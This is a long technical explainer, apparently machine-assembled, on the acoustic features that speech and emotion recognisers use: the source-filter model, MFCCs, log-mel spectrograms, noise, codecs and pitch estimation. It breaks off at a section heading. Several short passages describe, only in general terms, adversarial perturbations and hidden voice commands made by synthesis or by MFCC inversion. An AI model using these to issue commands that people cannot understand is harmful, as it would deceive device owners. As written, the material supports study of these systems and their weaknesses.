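# Acoustic features in emotion recognition and voice command systems, and how each can be manipulated

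## What emotion and voice command systems measure in a sound

A voice command system carries out spoken requests, such as setting a timer or unlocking a door. An emotion recogniser predicts the speaker's emotion from the same kind of recording. Both reduce sound to measurements called acoustic features. The classic features fall into four families: the shape of the spectrum (how a sound's energy spreads over low and high frequencies), pitch, loudness and timing. The last three make up prosody, the part of speech that is distinct from its words. Anyone who can change these measurements, or create a sound that has the right ones, may be able to change what the system does.

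### The voice as source and filter

Speech scientists model the voice as a source of sound followed by a filter. Gunnar Fant set out the model in the mid-twentieth century, building on X-ray studies of vowels by Tsutomu Chiba and Masato Kajiyama.

In a vowel, the source is the vocal folds. Air from the lungs makes them open and close at a regular rate, the fundamental frequency or F0, which listeners hear as pitch. The resulting buzz has energy at F0 and at its whole-number multiples, the harmonics. In "s" and "f", the source is the noise of air passing through a narrow gap, which has no regular repetition and so no pitch. A "z" uses both sources at once.

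The filter is the vocal tract, meaning the throat, mouth and nose. It resonates, which strengthens some frequencies and weakens others. If E(f) is the strength of the source at frequency f, and H(f) is how much the tract boosts or cuts that frequency, then the sound leaving the mouth has strength

S(f) = E(f) × H(f)

H is a smooth curve that largely sets the sound's spectral envelope, and its resonances produce the peaks called formants. Moving from "ee" to "ah" on a held note changes H and leaves the source mostly unchanged. Singing a scale on "ah" does the reverse.

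Pitch therefore comes from the source, while spectral shape comes mainly from the filter. Because the tongue and lips set the filter, spectral shape carries much of what distinguishes one word from another. It also partly reflects the speaker's body, since a shorter vocal tract gives higher formants (the average length is about 16.9 cm in men and 14.1 cm in women). Loudness depends first on how hard the lungs drive the source, although a wider mouth also lets more sound out. Timing depends on when the speaker moves the source and the filter.

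The model usually treats source and filter as independent, which is only roughly true. A person who shouts tends to raise their pitch, open their jaw and push out more air at the same time. Because the four families are correlated in real speech, software that edits only one of them can produce combinations that a human voice rarely would.

### From air pressure to numbers

A microphone turns air pressure into a stream of samples. Apple's *Hey Siri*, a 2017 account of the detector that wakes the company's voice assistant, gives a rate of 16,000 samples a second, enough to represent frequencies up to 8,000 Hz. A single sample cannot show pitch or identify a vowel, so software divides the stream into frames short enough that the mouth hardly moves within one. Frames usually last 10 to 30 milliseconds, according to *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis* (McLoughlin, Pham and colleagues,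 2026). The software applies a "window" that fades each frame in and out, because an abrupt cut would spread energy into frequencies where the sound had none. Frames overlap to make up for the faded edges. Typically, each frame is 30 milliseconds long and starts 10 milliseconds after the previous one.

A Fourier transform then measures how strong each frequency is within the frame:

X(k) = | Σ w(n) · x(n) · e^(−2πjkn/N) |, summed over n = 0 to N − 1

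Here x(n) are the N samples of the frame, w(n) is the window and X(k) is the strength of the k-th frequency. The vertical bars keep the size of each component and drop its phase, or where in its cycle it starts. Stacking the results frame by frame gives a spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time on one axis and frequency on the other.

Human hearing separates low frequencies more finely than high ones, and most speech systems copy this with the mel scale, m = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700). The step from 100 to 200 Hz covers 133 mels, while one from 4,000 to 4,100 Hz covers about 24. A bank of overlapping filters, evenly spaced in mels, adds up the energy in each band, and the logarithm of those sums is the log-mel spectrogram. Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) compress each frame of the spectrogram into a few numbers that summarise the spectral envelope.

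All of these are frame measurements. A three-second sentence yields about 300 frames at 10-millisecond steps and a longer sentence yields more, but older classifiers need a list of fixed length. Systems can produce one with functionals. These are statistics, such as a mean or a range, that reduce a measurement's values across all frames to one number per utterance. *A Comparison of Machine Learning Algorithms and Feature Sets* (Doğdu, Kessler and colleagues, 2022) gives the counts for some common feature sets. The emobase set starts with 26 frame measurements, adds the rate of change of each, and ends with 988 numbers per utterance. Another set, from a 2009 research competition, turns 16 frame measurements into 384 numbers. The eGeMAPS set, a standard in research on emotional voices, has 88.

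Functionals are convenient, but they discard a lot of information, including the order of the frames. Shuffling the frames of a sentence would not change its average pitch or pitch range.

### One recording, two systems

Suppose that someone says "Hey Siri, set a timer for three minutes" in an irritated voice.

On a phone, a small detector runs all the time and looks only for the wake word, the phrase that activates the assistant. In the 2017 design, Apple feeds about twenty frames at a time, 0.2 seconds of mel-scaled sound, to a small neural network. The network gives a probability for each of about twenty classes of sound: the successive parts of "Hey Siri", silence, and other speech. A second calculation checks whether the right sounds arrive in the right order:

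F(i,t) = max{ s(i) + F(i,t−1), m(i−1) + F(i−1,t−1) } + q(i,t)

F(i,t) is the running score for having reached the i-th part of the phrase at time t, and q(i,t) is the network's log score for that part at that time. The terms s and m, for staying on a part or moving to the next, come from the durations of those sounds in training speech, so the score also depends on timing. If the final score passes a threshold, a larger network checks the same audio. The main speech recogniser can still cancel the activation if it transcribes the phrase as something else, such as "Hey Seriously".

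The mel filter bank smooths out the fine detail that the vocal folds leave in the spectrum, so the detector depends on the spectral envelope and the order of sounds, and very little on pitch. A speaker's irritation should therefore make little difference to the detector.

Apple's 2017 design also compares the voice with five phrases the owner recorded during set-up, to judge whether the owner is speaking. The later system in Apple's *Voice Trigger*, from the time of iOS 17, keeps a check of this kind and also judges whether the whole utterance was meant for the device. *Voice Trigger* gives "seriously" and "cereal" as examples of phrases that can set off the trigger by mistake. The speech recogniser also tends to "hallucinate" the wake word because its training data contain the phrase so often. One of the later checks therefore ignores the transcript and uses only the sound, including its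 prosody.

Once the phone-sized assistant in *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) is awake, a speech detector marks where talking starts and stops, a speech recogniser transcribes the words as they arrive, and another model estimates whether the sentence is complete. A language model then writes the reply and a synthesiser speaks it. The wearable assistant in *Lessons Learned from Developing a Privacy-Preserving Multimodal Wearable for Local Voice-and-Vision Inference* (2025) works similarly, with a routing step that sends the transcript to whichever component should handle it. In designs like these, everything after the transcript works on text, so the component that sets a timer, for example, cannot check whether a person spoke at all.

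Newer designs make these stages less distinct. In June 2026 Apple introduced an on-device model that takes in several kinds of input and handles both dictation and speech output. Human judges preferred its dictation in 44.7% of comparisons with the older system, and the older system's in 17.6%. *Training Intelligent Voice Assistant Wakeup with Controllable Synthetic Conversations* (Krzywicki and Wodnicki, 2026) proposes a small model that decides from the conversation itself whether to activate the assistant, which may make the wake word unnecessary.

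The emotion recogniser starts from the same samples and frames, but in its classic form it never produces a transcript. It turns the frame measurements into functionals and passes them to a classifier trained on labelled examples. Doğdu and colleagues compared seven classifiers and four feature sets on 535 recordings of ten German actors, who spoke ten everyday sentences in seven emotional states. The best combination, a support vector machine with the emobase features, labelled 87.85% of the recordings correctly. Sadness was the easiest state to recognise and happiness the hardest. A neural network with the same features labelled 14 of the 71 happy recordings as angry. Ten actors repeating ten sentences are very different from ordinary talk, so the overall score is weak evidence of how well such a system would handle the irritated request for a timer.

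### Arousal, valence and where the labels come from

Two scales that researchers often use in place of named emotions help explain the confusion of happiness with anger. Arousal runs from calm to excited, and valence from unpleasant to pleasant. Happiness and anger lie at opposite ends of valence, but both are high in arousal, so a loud, high-pitched, fast voice fits either.

These values come from listeners' judgments, not from an instrument. According to *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* (2026), at least five people rate each clip in MSP-Podcast, a large collection of English podcast clips, from 1 to 7, and the score is their average. In *Investigating Affect Mining Techniques for Annotation Sample Selection* (2025), listeners rated a Finnish collection by moving sliders between −1 and 1 to record their "subjective perception". The number of listeners also varies between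 datasets. *More Similar than Dissimilar* (2025) reports 12,913 annotators for the training part of MSP-Podcast and six for IEMOCAP, a dataset of acted dialogues.

Acted datasets offer another kind of label, the emotion the actor was asked to perform. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2026) compared this requested emotion with five listeners' judgements for each of 6,902 Italian clips. Single judgements matched the requested emotion 66.4% of the time, and the most common answer among the five matched it for 79.1% of clips. Listeners confused fear with sadness and joy with surprise more than any other pairs. Among models trained on these clips, the best at predicting the requested emotion had an average recall of 0.825 across the seven emotions, and the best at predicting the listeners' majority answer reached 0.746. These are different tasks,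 and neither score measures how well a model detects what the speakers felt.

*Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) argues that such disagreement is partly information about how people hear emotion and should not all be treated as noise. This also matters when testing manipulated recordings. If an edit changes the words a system transcribes from a command, anyone can find the error by comparing the transcript with what the speaker said. But if an edit raises the pitch of a sad recording and the predicted emotion changes to joy, the recogniser has made an error only if people still hear sadness. Without playing the edited recording to listeners, researchers cannot tell whether the recogniser made an error or responded correctly to a changed voice.

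### From hand-made to learned features

Engineers chose the older features by hand. *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (2026) describes the usual method, in which a toolkit such as openSMILE extracts pitch, energy and MFCCs, computes summary statistics called functionals, and passes them to a simple classifier. No single feature set proved best for all speakers and conditions. McLoughlin and colleagues suggest this is because MFCCs smooth away fine spectral detail and functionals hide brief events. They think this probably contributes to the sharp drop in emotion recognisers' accuracy from one dataset to another.

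Neural networks made it practical to use the log-mel spectrogram as input and learn the useful patterns through training. Self-supervised speech models such as wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM start from the raw waveform and learn their own features from large amounts of unlabelled speech. A small classifier then predicts emotion from those features. *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) notes that these features capture linguistic as well as acoustic properties. An emotion recogniser that uses them can therefore respond to the words as well as the tone, so changing the tone alone may not change its output.

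Functionals, which are statistics that summarize a feature over time, are still used with learned features. *Investigating the Impact of Word Informativeness on Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) summarizes the wav2vec 2.0 features of each speech segment by their mean and standard deviation, as earlier work did with pitch and loudness.

The learned features have no labels such as "pitch" or "second formant", and *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) says that nobody yet understands how these models encode emotional information. The older measurements have physical meanings, so they can help interpret the learned features. Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026), in *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features*, averaged a model's features over each utterance and looked for the directions along which the averages varied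 most. In WavLM, the direction of greatest variation tracked pitch and the speaker's gender. The next tracked loudness and speaking rate, and a later one tracked the second formant.

They then moved recordings along a direction and rebuilt the sound. Moving along the first direction shifted average pitch anywhere between 100 and 300 Hz, while loudness changed by only about 5 decibels. Several characteristics did not change systematically, including the first formant and jitter, the small irregularities in pitch from one cycle to the next. Some directions also matched the measurements only loosely. On one set of recordings, the direction for loudness explained about 40% of its variation. Because the method averages over whole utterances, it captures the kind of voice better than how the pitch moves within a sentence. Still, the experiment is good evidence that at least one of the newer models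 represents the older quantities. A tester can change pitch by a known amount and see whether the model's answer changes, without understanding the model's own features.

### Why different sounds can share a value

Every feature discards information. Mathematically, it is a many-to-one function φ, so two different sounds x and y can give φ(x) = φ(y). Three seconds of audio at 16,000 samples a second contain 48,000 numbers, which eGeMAPS reduces to 88. Holding those 88 values fixed puts 88 constraints on the 48,000 samples, which generally leaves about 47,900 independent ways to alter the sound. A log-mel spectrogram with 80 bands and 100 frames a second keeps far more, at 8,000 numbers per second, but it still has only half as many numbers as the audio and discards the phase.

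Recognition also depends on discarding information. A speech recogniser has to ignore most of the difference between a child's "stop" and an adult's. Human hearing discards information too, and the mel scale is meant to discard roughly the same information. Manipulation is possible where the two don't match, because two sounds can then be alike to a system but quite different to a listener, or the reverse.

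### Editing, perturbing and synthesising

Resynthesis software splits a real speech recording into features, changes some of them and rebuilds the sound, for example with the same words at a higher pitch. The words usually remain intelligible and people can often hear the change, so listening tests are especially important for this method.

An adversarial perturbation also alters a real recording x, but does so by adding a small signal δ, so the system receives x + δ. The attacker computes δ from the model's responses and limits its size so that people notice little or nothing. The attacker doesn't need to decide in advance which feature to change, because the calculation finds a combination of features that changes the output. That combination may have no simple description in terms of pitch or formants.

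A sound can be synthesised from scratch, without a recording of the words or the emotion, by building it to have the feature values that the system associates with them, perhaps out of tones and noise. This method can produce hidden voice commands, which a speech recogniser recognises as commands but people do not understand. It can also produce sounds that match the profile of an emotion. An emotion label is usually checked against the speaker's feelings or intentions, but these sounds have no speaker, so listeners' judgements are the only reference.

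## How MFCCs are computed, what they discard and how they change

Speech recognisers relied on MFCCs for decades, and many emotion recognisers still use them. The "cepstral" in the name comes from "cepstrum", which is "spectrum" with its first four letters reversed, because the calculation amounts to taking a spectrum of a spectrum. *Comparison of Parametric Representations for Monosyllabic Word Recognition in Continuously Spoken Sentences* (Davis and Mermelstein, 1980) tested MFCCs against four other descriptions of the spectrum on 52 one-syllable words, and MFCCs gave the fewest errors. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, chose MFCCs because the speech industry already used them widely, and its *Distributed speech recognition; Front-end feature extraction algorithm; Compression algorithms* (2003) set out one exact version of the calculation for mobile phones.

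The calculation turns a frame of 400 samples into 13 numbers. Most of the steps discard information, and each loss can give two different sounds the same MFCCs.

### From 400 samples to 13 numbers

At 16,000 samples a second, a 25-millisecond frame holds 400 samples. In the ETSI version a new frame starts every 160 samples, which makes 100 frames a second. Before measuring anything, the software evens out the spectrum with a simple filter:

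y(n) = x(n) − 0.97 · x(n−1)

Pre-emphasis subtracts most of the previous sample from each sample of the signal. Neighbouring samples of a low-frequency sound are nearly equal, so the subtraction almost cancels the sound, while the highest frequencies come out at nearly twice their original amplitude. This partly compensates for voiced speech being much weaker at high frequencies than at low ones.

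The software then applies the window and Fourier transform described earlier to y(n), and squares the strength X(k) of each frequency to get its power:

P(k) = X(k)²

The software pads the frame with zeros to 512 points, a length that suits the fast Fourier transform. The transform gives 257 usable values, one every 31.25 Hz from 0 to 8,000 Hz. Overlap between frames reduces the information lost by discarding the phase. Consecutive frames share 240 of their 400 samples, so only some phases fit all the frames at once.

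The mel filters discard far more. ETSI spaces 23 bands evenly on the mel scale between 64 and 8,000 Hz, about 114 mels apart. The energy in band b is

M(b) = Σ T_b(k) · P(k)

where the weight T_b(k) is a triangle. It rises from 0 at the centre of the band below to 1 at the band's own centre, then falls to 0 at the centre of the band above. (ETSI's standard adds up magnitudes here, but Davis and Mermelstein and most later versions add up powers, as in this formula.)

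The first band runs from 64 to about 236 Hz and the last from about 6,400 to 8,000 Hz. A voice with an F0 of 120 Hz has one harmonic in the first band and 13 in the last. The last band keeps only the weighted total of those 13, so it gives the same value for a set of harmonics as for a hiss of equal energy.

Some harmonic detail remains at the low end of the mel scale. If F0 is 250 Hz, the bands near 250 and 500 Hz have high energy and the band between them has little, which leaves a ripple unrelated to the vocal tract. MFCCs therefore retain some information about pitch. This may be why Davis and Mermelstein had better results for the speaker with the lower voice, though they tested only two speakers and said that such differences needed more study.

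Next comes the logarithm, L(b) = ln M(b). It shrinks the huge range of energies in speech, and it also turns multiplication into addition. For the source E(f) and the filter H(f) of a voiced sound, this gives

ln S(f)² = ln E(f)² + ln H(f)²

The smooth curve of the vocal tract and the ripple of the vocal folds now lie on top of each other as a sum, and a method that separates slow variation from fast variation can pull them apart. The discrete cosine transform does this:

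c(i) = Σ L(b) · cos(π · i · (b − 0.5) / 23), summed over b = 1 to 23

Each coefficient c(i) measures how closely the 23 log energies follow a cosine wave with i half-cycles across the bands. All 23 coefficients together determine the log energies exactly, but keeping only c(0) to c(12) discards the fastest variation from band to band and with it most of the remaining traces of the harmonics.

Higher-order coefficients tend to be smaller in magnitude. *Feature Normalisation for Robust Speech Recognition* (2015) describes the usual remedy, a "lifter" that rescales the coefficients so that they have roughly equal weight. The rescaling adds no information, but it keeps the first few coefficients from dominating any comparison between two frames.

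Thirteen numbers describe one frame and say nothing about movement, so engineers add differences over time. The simplest version is

d(t) = [c(t+1) − c(t−1)] / 2

Applying the same formula to d gives a second difference, which shows whether the change is speeding up or slowing down. With both differences included, each frame has 39 numbers, the input size that *Including STDP to eligibility propagation in multi-layer recurrent spiking neural networks* (2022) reports. According to *Bridging Biological Hearing and Neuromorphic Computing* (2026), the differences improve speech recognition significantly. A network that receives several frames at once can learn to compute them, although McLoughlin and colleagues point out that this requires extra parameters and training time.

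ETSI's standard also shows how little data a recogniser can work with. One second of 16-bit audio takes 256,000 bits, while the compressed MFCCs for that second take 4,800, including an energy value and protection against transmission errors.

### What low and high coefficients describe

Coefficient 0 is the sum of the log energies, a measure of overall level. Coefficient 1 gives positive weight to the low bands and negative weight to the high ones, so it measures spectral tilt, or how steeply energy falls towards high frequencies. Coefficient 2 compares the two ends of the spectrum with the middle. The cosine for coefficient 12 completes six full waves across the 23 bands, so each wave covers fewer than four bands.

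These shapes suggest why emotion recognisers can work with fewer coefficients than speech recognisers. A person who speaks with more effort puts relatively more energy into high frequencies, which flattens the tilt and lowers coefficient 1. This broad change across the spectrum is associated with high arousal. Telling "s" from "sh" takes more detail, because both are hisses with most of their energy in the upper bands and they differ largely in where the hiss peaks.

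Eyben (2016), in the paper that defines eGeMAPS, makes this argument from the shapes of the cosines and cites studies in which automatic selection favoured the lower coefficients for judging emotion and other non-verbal traits. eGeMAPS therefore uses only coefficients 1 to 4. Eyben hedges the claim that higher coefficients matter more for phonetic content with "presumably".

The word recognition results from 1980 only partly support that half. When Davis and Mermelstein cut the number of coefficients from ten to six, accuracy stayed at 96.5% for one speaker and fell from 95.0% to 92.0% for the other. In an earlier experiment with four speakers, two coefficients were enough for 96% accuracy on a set of twelve similar words, such as "skit", "spit" and "slit". Their systems matched whole sequences of frames, so changes in a coefficient over time could make up for the lack of detail in each frame.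 The number of coefficients a recogniser needs depends on the speaker and on how many words it has to tell apart.

McLoughlin and colleagues warn that the smoothing in MFCCs can remove high-frequency cues that researchers have linked to arousal, so emotion does not necessarily lie only in the low coefficients.

### Why many networks stop at the log-mel spectrogram

Many current networks omit the cosine transform and take the log-mel spectrogram as input. *High-Throughput Serving of Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe with Regime-Aware Megakernels and Kernel Fusion* (2026) describes a speech recogniser that does this, and *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go* (2026) describes the same kind of input for the audio part of Google's Gemma 4. The frames have hardly changed since ETSI's standard. *Au-M-ol* (2026), a medical speech model built on OpenAI's Whisper Large-V2, uses 25-millisecond windows every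 10 milliseconds with 80 mel bands. LFM2-Audio, an audio language model in the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), uses the same timing but 128 bands.

Mel filters overlap and the spectral envelope is smooth, so neighbouring bands rise and fall together. The cosine transform removes most of this correlation, which helped older statistical recognisers because they often treated their inputs as if they varied independently. Neural networks handle correlated inputs better, as *Anonymizing Speech* (2023) explains, so they benefit less from the transform.

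In a log-mel spectrogram, a formant is a bump in a few neighbouring bands, which a convolutional network can find because it detects small local patterns. The cosine transform used to compute MFCCs obscures such patterns by mixing every band into every coefficient. *Deep Representation Learning in Speech Processing* (2020) also objects that the transform removes information and destroys spatial relations. In emotion recognition, *Characterizing Types of Convolution in Deep Convolutional Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) treats the cosine transform as a network layer with fixed weights, and reports an advantage for a layer that learns its weights from the data.

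The practical gain can be small, though. *Dynamic Fusion Multimodal Network for SpeechWellness Detection* (2025) trained the same type of network on log-mel features and on MFCCs, both with 128 mel filters, to judge speakers' wellness from three speaking tasks. Log-mel scored higher on two tasks (53% to 52%, and 54% to 47%) and lower on the third (48% to 53%). Combining the tasks gave 49% for log-mel and 48% for MFCCs, which is too close to favour either. The 2020 survey also cites work in which the choice of features mattered less than network design and the amount of training data.

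MFCCs are a fixed linear function of the log-mel values, so an edit that doesn't change the log-mel spectrogram doesn't change the MFCCs either. However, an edit can change the log-mel spectrogram without changing the MFCCs if it alters only the fine variation that MFCCs drop.

### Louder speech and a different microphone

Suppose that someone doubles the amplitude of a recording. Power is amplitude squared, so the energy in every band grows fourfold, and every log energy rises by the same amount:

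ln(4 · M(b)) = ln M(b) + ln 4 = L(b) + 1.386

Doubling a signal's amplitude raises each of the 23 log band energies by ln 4, or 1.386. Coefficient 0 is the sum of these, so it rises by about 31.9. (If the bands use magnitudes instead of energies, as in ETSI's standard, each log value rises by ln 2, or 0.693, and coefficient 0 rises by about 15.9.) The other coefficients don't change, because their cosine weights add up to zero across the bands, which cancels any constant added to every band.

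Turning up the volume therefore has almost no effect on a recogniser that ignores coefficient 0, as Davis and Mermelstein's did. They thought that including changes in level over time might have helped it distinguish some of the pairs it confused, such as "pool" and "fool". Shouting, however, changes many coefficients because it alters the spectral tilt and the formants as well as the level.

Suppose the speaker switches to a different microphone. Every microphone picks up some frequencies more strongly than others. If its response multiplies the power in band b by roughly R(b), the log energy in that band changes by about ln R(b), whatever the speaker is saying. After the cosine transform, these changes become a nearly constant vector h added to the MFCCs of every frame. The vector can vary slightly because the response may differ within a band, so its effect depends on where in the band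 the sound's energy lies.

Subtracting the average over the recording removes h:

(c(t) + h) − (c̄ + h) = c(t) − c̄

If one coefficient takes the values 4, 7 and 1 in three frames, its mean is 4, and subtracting the mean gives 0, 3 and −3. A microphone that adds 2 to each value changes them to 6, 9 and 3 and the mean to 6, so subtracting the mean again gives 0, 3 and −3. The microphone doesn't affect the time differences d(t) even without subtracting the mean, because h cancels out of them.

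Many systems also divide by the standard deviation, so that each coefficient has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This mean and variance normalisation helps a little with noise, which tends to narrow the range of the coefficients. It works poorly on very short recordings, because a few frames give a bad estimate of the mean. If the recording is a single steady "ah", the mean is almost the same as the vowel's own coefficients, so subtracting it removes most of what identifies the vowel.

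Emotion recognition has a further problem, because some of the evidence for emotion is in the average MFCCs. If a system subtracts each recording's own mean and then computes the mean MFCCs as functionals, those means are zero for every recording. Normalising over a larger set is safer. Eyben tried using the mean and variance of the training data, of each speaker, and of the training and test sets separately. Normalising by speaker keeps the difference between one person's calm and angry recordings while removing some of what is specific to that person's voice and microphone.

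### Filters and formant shifts

Any fixed filter behaves like the microphone, so mean subtraction undoes a gentle bass boost or the muffling of a phone in a pocket. It fails if the filter changes during the recording, such as when a hand moves across the microphone. It also can't restore frequencies that a filter has removed. Traditional telephone audio has 8,000 samples a second, so it contains nothing above 4,000 Hz, which leaves five of ETSI's 23 bands without speech. *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go* converts telephone audio to 16,000 samples a second before computing features. This gives the input the shape the network requires but doesn't restore the missing frequencies.

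Moving the formants instead shifts the pattern along the frequency axis. The vocal tract averages 16.9 cm in men and 14.1 cm in women. A simple tube of the longer length has its second resonance at about 1,520 Hz, and one of the shorter length has it at about 1,820 Hz. All the resonances rise by the same factor, 1.2, which moves the second one up by about 144 mels, or 1.26 bands.

The effect of a 1.26-band shift depends on the coefficient. The full wave behind coefficient 1 would span 46 bands, so the shift is under 3% of a cycle and changes little. The wave behind coefficient 12 spans 3.8 bands, so the same shift is a third of a cycle and can reverse the coefficient's sign. Software that simulates a different vocal tract length therefore disturbs the details that help tell words apart much more than the tilt.

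Listeners usually hear a modest frequency shift as another person saying the same words. A large shift is more likely to mislead both people and machines, because moving a pattern far enough in frequency can completely change the sound it represents, as McLoughlin and colleagues note. Some older recognisers estimated a stretching factor for each speaker and adjusted the mel filters to match. Modern ones mostly learn to tolerate these differences by training on varied voices.

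### Noise and reverberation

Noise adds to the power of speech, and the logarithm makes the effect very uneven. If a band contains speech power S and noise power N, then on average

ln(S + N) = ln S + ln(1 + N/S)

Adding noise raises the log energy by only 0.01 at a formant peak where speech is 100 times stronger than the noise. The rise is 0.69 where the two are equal, and 4.6 in a quiet gap where the noise is 100 times stronger. Noise therefore fills the valleys between formants and masks faint consonants, while the peaks of loud vowels hardly change. Because the change depends on the speech, subtracting a mean can't remove it. The cosine transform also spreads changes across coefficients, so a whistle that affects one mel band changes one value of a log-mel spectrogram but can change all 13 MFCCs.

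Reverberation adds delayed copies of the speech. Echoes that arrive within a few milliseconds act much like a fixed filter, and mean subtraction removes most of their effect. Later echoes spread energy from one frame into many that follow. In a room where sound takes 0.6 seconds to fade by 60 decibels, it fades by about 1 decibel per 10-millisecond step. A tenth of a second after a loud vowel ends, its echo has dropped by only 10 decibels and can still mask a soft consonant.

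*REMORA* (2026), which describes a voice assistant that helps people remember things, reports that mild reverberation harmed the assistant's transcription as much as substantial noise did. Noise made the assistant replace words with wrong ones but seldom drop or add any. In a spoken command, a wrong word may still make a valid instruction.

Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026), in *FFASR*, measured the effect on many more systems. They recorded 15 people reading English sentences in a room without echoes, then simulated how the recordings would sound in 14 furnished rooms with other noises. The table gives the word error rates of the 15 leading recognisers. A signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels means the speech has ten times the power of the noise.

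| Condition | Mean | Best system | Worst system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close microphone, no echo | 4.4% | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| Room, speech at least 14 dB above noise | 10.1% | 6.7% | 15.1% |
| Room, 8 to 12 dB | 20.5% | 13.9% | 29.5% |
| Room, −2 to 6 dB | 41.3% | 28.4% | 57.0% |

Recognisers that are almost equal on clean speech differ in error rate by nearly 29 percentage points in the hardest condition. A moving talker added 1.3 to 2.7 points on average. The simulation seems realistic, since the mean error rate in one office was 27.7% with simulated echoes and 29.0% with measured ones. At low signal-to-noise ratios, Saini and colleagues also found systems that made up so many words that their error rates passed 100%, whereas *REMORA* found substitutions.

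*Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) found that random noise at 10 decibels had little effect on overall word error rates, although strong reverberation raised them for some models. This is compatible with the larger effect in *FFASR*, which combined noise with distance and echoes, and used 13 non-native English speakers out of 15. A steady hiss added directly to a recording is probably one of the easier kinds of noise to tolerate, so a recogniser that handles it may still fail when the speaker is across a living room.

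Most of these recognisers take log-mel input, and none of the experiments isolates the effect of MFCCs. The experiments show that changing the spectral envelope considerably impairs recognition, even in networks trained on plenty of altered audio.

### Compression

Audio codecs, the programs that compress sound for storage or transmission, drop detail that listeners are unlikely to miss. Losing this detail may still harm speech recognition, because the logarithm turns a small loss of energy in a quiet band into a large change in L(b). ETSI wrote its standard partly because heavy compression on mobile networks was harming recognition. Under the standard, the phone computes MFCCs from the original sound and sends them over a data channel with error protection.

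Neural codecs bring a new version of the problem. They convert speech into a short series of codes, from which a network generates a plausible sound. Okocha and Grant (2026), in *How Robust Are Neural Audio Codecs for African Speech?*, tested seven codecs on three collections of African speech and found that compression raised word error rates. Retraining 1 to 3% of a codec's parameters on about 35 hours of African speech brought recognition closer to its level on uncompressed audio, which suggests that the codecs had learned too little about those voices.

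Speech from a codec can also sound natural but be hard to recognise. *Optimising Neural Speech Codecs for 300bps Communication using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several codecs on difficult English recordings. The original recordings had a word error rate of 2.81% and a score of 3.50 on UTMOS, an automatic estimate of how natural speech sounds. One codec's output scored higher on UTMOS, at 3.93, but had an error rate of 14.4%. Two others had almost identical UTMOS scores, 3.90 and 3.91, but error rates of 4.15% and 12.0%. A codec can generate clear, fluent speech with a wrong consonant, and a naturalness score doesn't measure that kind of error.

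### Rebuilding sound from MFCCs

Reconstructing sound from MFCCs requires reversing the steps that produced them, but the information needed to reverse three of those steps is missing. One second of audio has 16,000 samples but only 1,300 MFCCs, so a given set of MFCCs usually matches an enormous number of waveforms.

The first gap is the missing coefficients. Adding 0.5 · cos(π · 20 · (b − 0.5) / 23) to each of the 23 log energies puts a ripple of about 2 decibels on the spectrum but leaves c(0) to c(12) unchanged, because cosines with different numbers of half-cycles are orthogonal in this transform. Only c(20) changes, which the calculation discards. Software that inverts MFCCs usually sets the missing coefficients to zero, which gives the smoothest spectrum that fits the remaining ones.

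The mel bands leave more to reconstruct, because the software has to work out the power at 257 frequencies from only 23 band energies. It can spread each band's energy evenly or concentrate it at the harmonics of any chosen pitch. Finally, it has to estimate the missing phases. A common method starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts it until the overlapping frames are roughly consistent. If the system also normalises its MFCCs, the original volume and the microphone's effect on the tone are lost too.

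An attacker can use this freedom to pick, from all the sounds that fit, one that people won't understand, and researchers have used inversion to make hidden voice commands. With ordinary choices, however, the result tends to be intelligible, because the MFCCs keep the broad shape of the spectrum in each frame, and with it the approximate formants, the rhythm and the changes in level. They lose nearly all of the pitch, along with the difference between a clear voice and a breathy one. Speech rebuilt from noise resembles a whisper, and speech rebuilt from pulses at a constant rate sounds robotic.

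To let people listen to the transmitted speech, ETSI therefore had to send more than MFCCs. ETSI's *Distributed speech recognition; Extended front-end feature extraction algorithm; Compression algorithms* (2003) adds two measurements to each frame, which the standards catalogue GlobalSpec lists as F0 and a "voicing class", a label for the kind of sound source. 3GPP, the body that sets mobile phone standards, accepted from earlier ETSI work that speech rebuilt from such features was intelligible, but listeners in Finnish and Chinese tests rated its quality below that of a phone codec running at only 4,750 bits a second.

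## How pitch contours are estimated and edited

MFCCs discard nearly all of the pitch information in a voice, so systems that need pitch measure it separately. A pitch contour is the series of F0 values across an utterance, usually one every 10 milliseconds, with gaps wherever the vocal folds stop vibrating. For instance, each "p" in "papa" leaves a gap, while "mama" gives an almost continuous contour.

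The F0 of a sound that repeats exactly is one divided by its period, the shortest time shift that leaves the sound unchanged. No voice repeats exactly because, as Aalto University's *Fundamental frequency (F0)* explains, the vocal folds are living tissue and their vibration fluctuates. Software therefore estimates the period by finding the shift at which the sound most closely matches itself, and its errors depend on how it measures the match.

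### Matching a sound with a delayed copy

Autocorrelation multiplies each sample by the sample a fixed distance later and adds up the products:

r(τ) = Σ x(j) · x(j + τ), summed over the samples j of a frame

The distance τ is called the lag. A 200 Hz voice recorded at 16,000 samples a second has a period of 16,000 / 200 = 80 samples, so at a lag of 80 each peak of the wave lines up with the next and r is large. The software computes r at every lag that corresponds to a plausible pitch, picks the lag with the highest r and reports the pitch as 16,000 / τ, here 200 Hz.

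However, a sound that repeats every 80 samples also repeats every 160. If a little noise lifts the peak at lag 160 above the one at lag 80, the software returns 100 Hz, which is an octave too low. The opposite octave error can happen when a formant near 400 Hz makes the second harmonic much stronger than the first. The sound then almost repeats every 40 samples, and the software may return 400 Hz. Limiting the search to the range of human voices doesn't solve this, because that range includes 100, 200 and 400 Hz.

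Lags measured in whole samples also give coarse pitch estimates. A lag of 79 gives 202.5 Hz and a lag of 81 gives 197.5 Hz, so good methods estimate the peak's position between samples.

### Boersma's corrections and the path search

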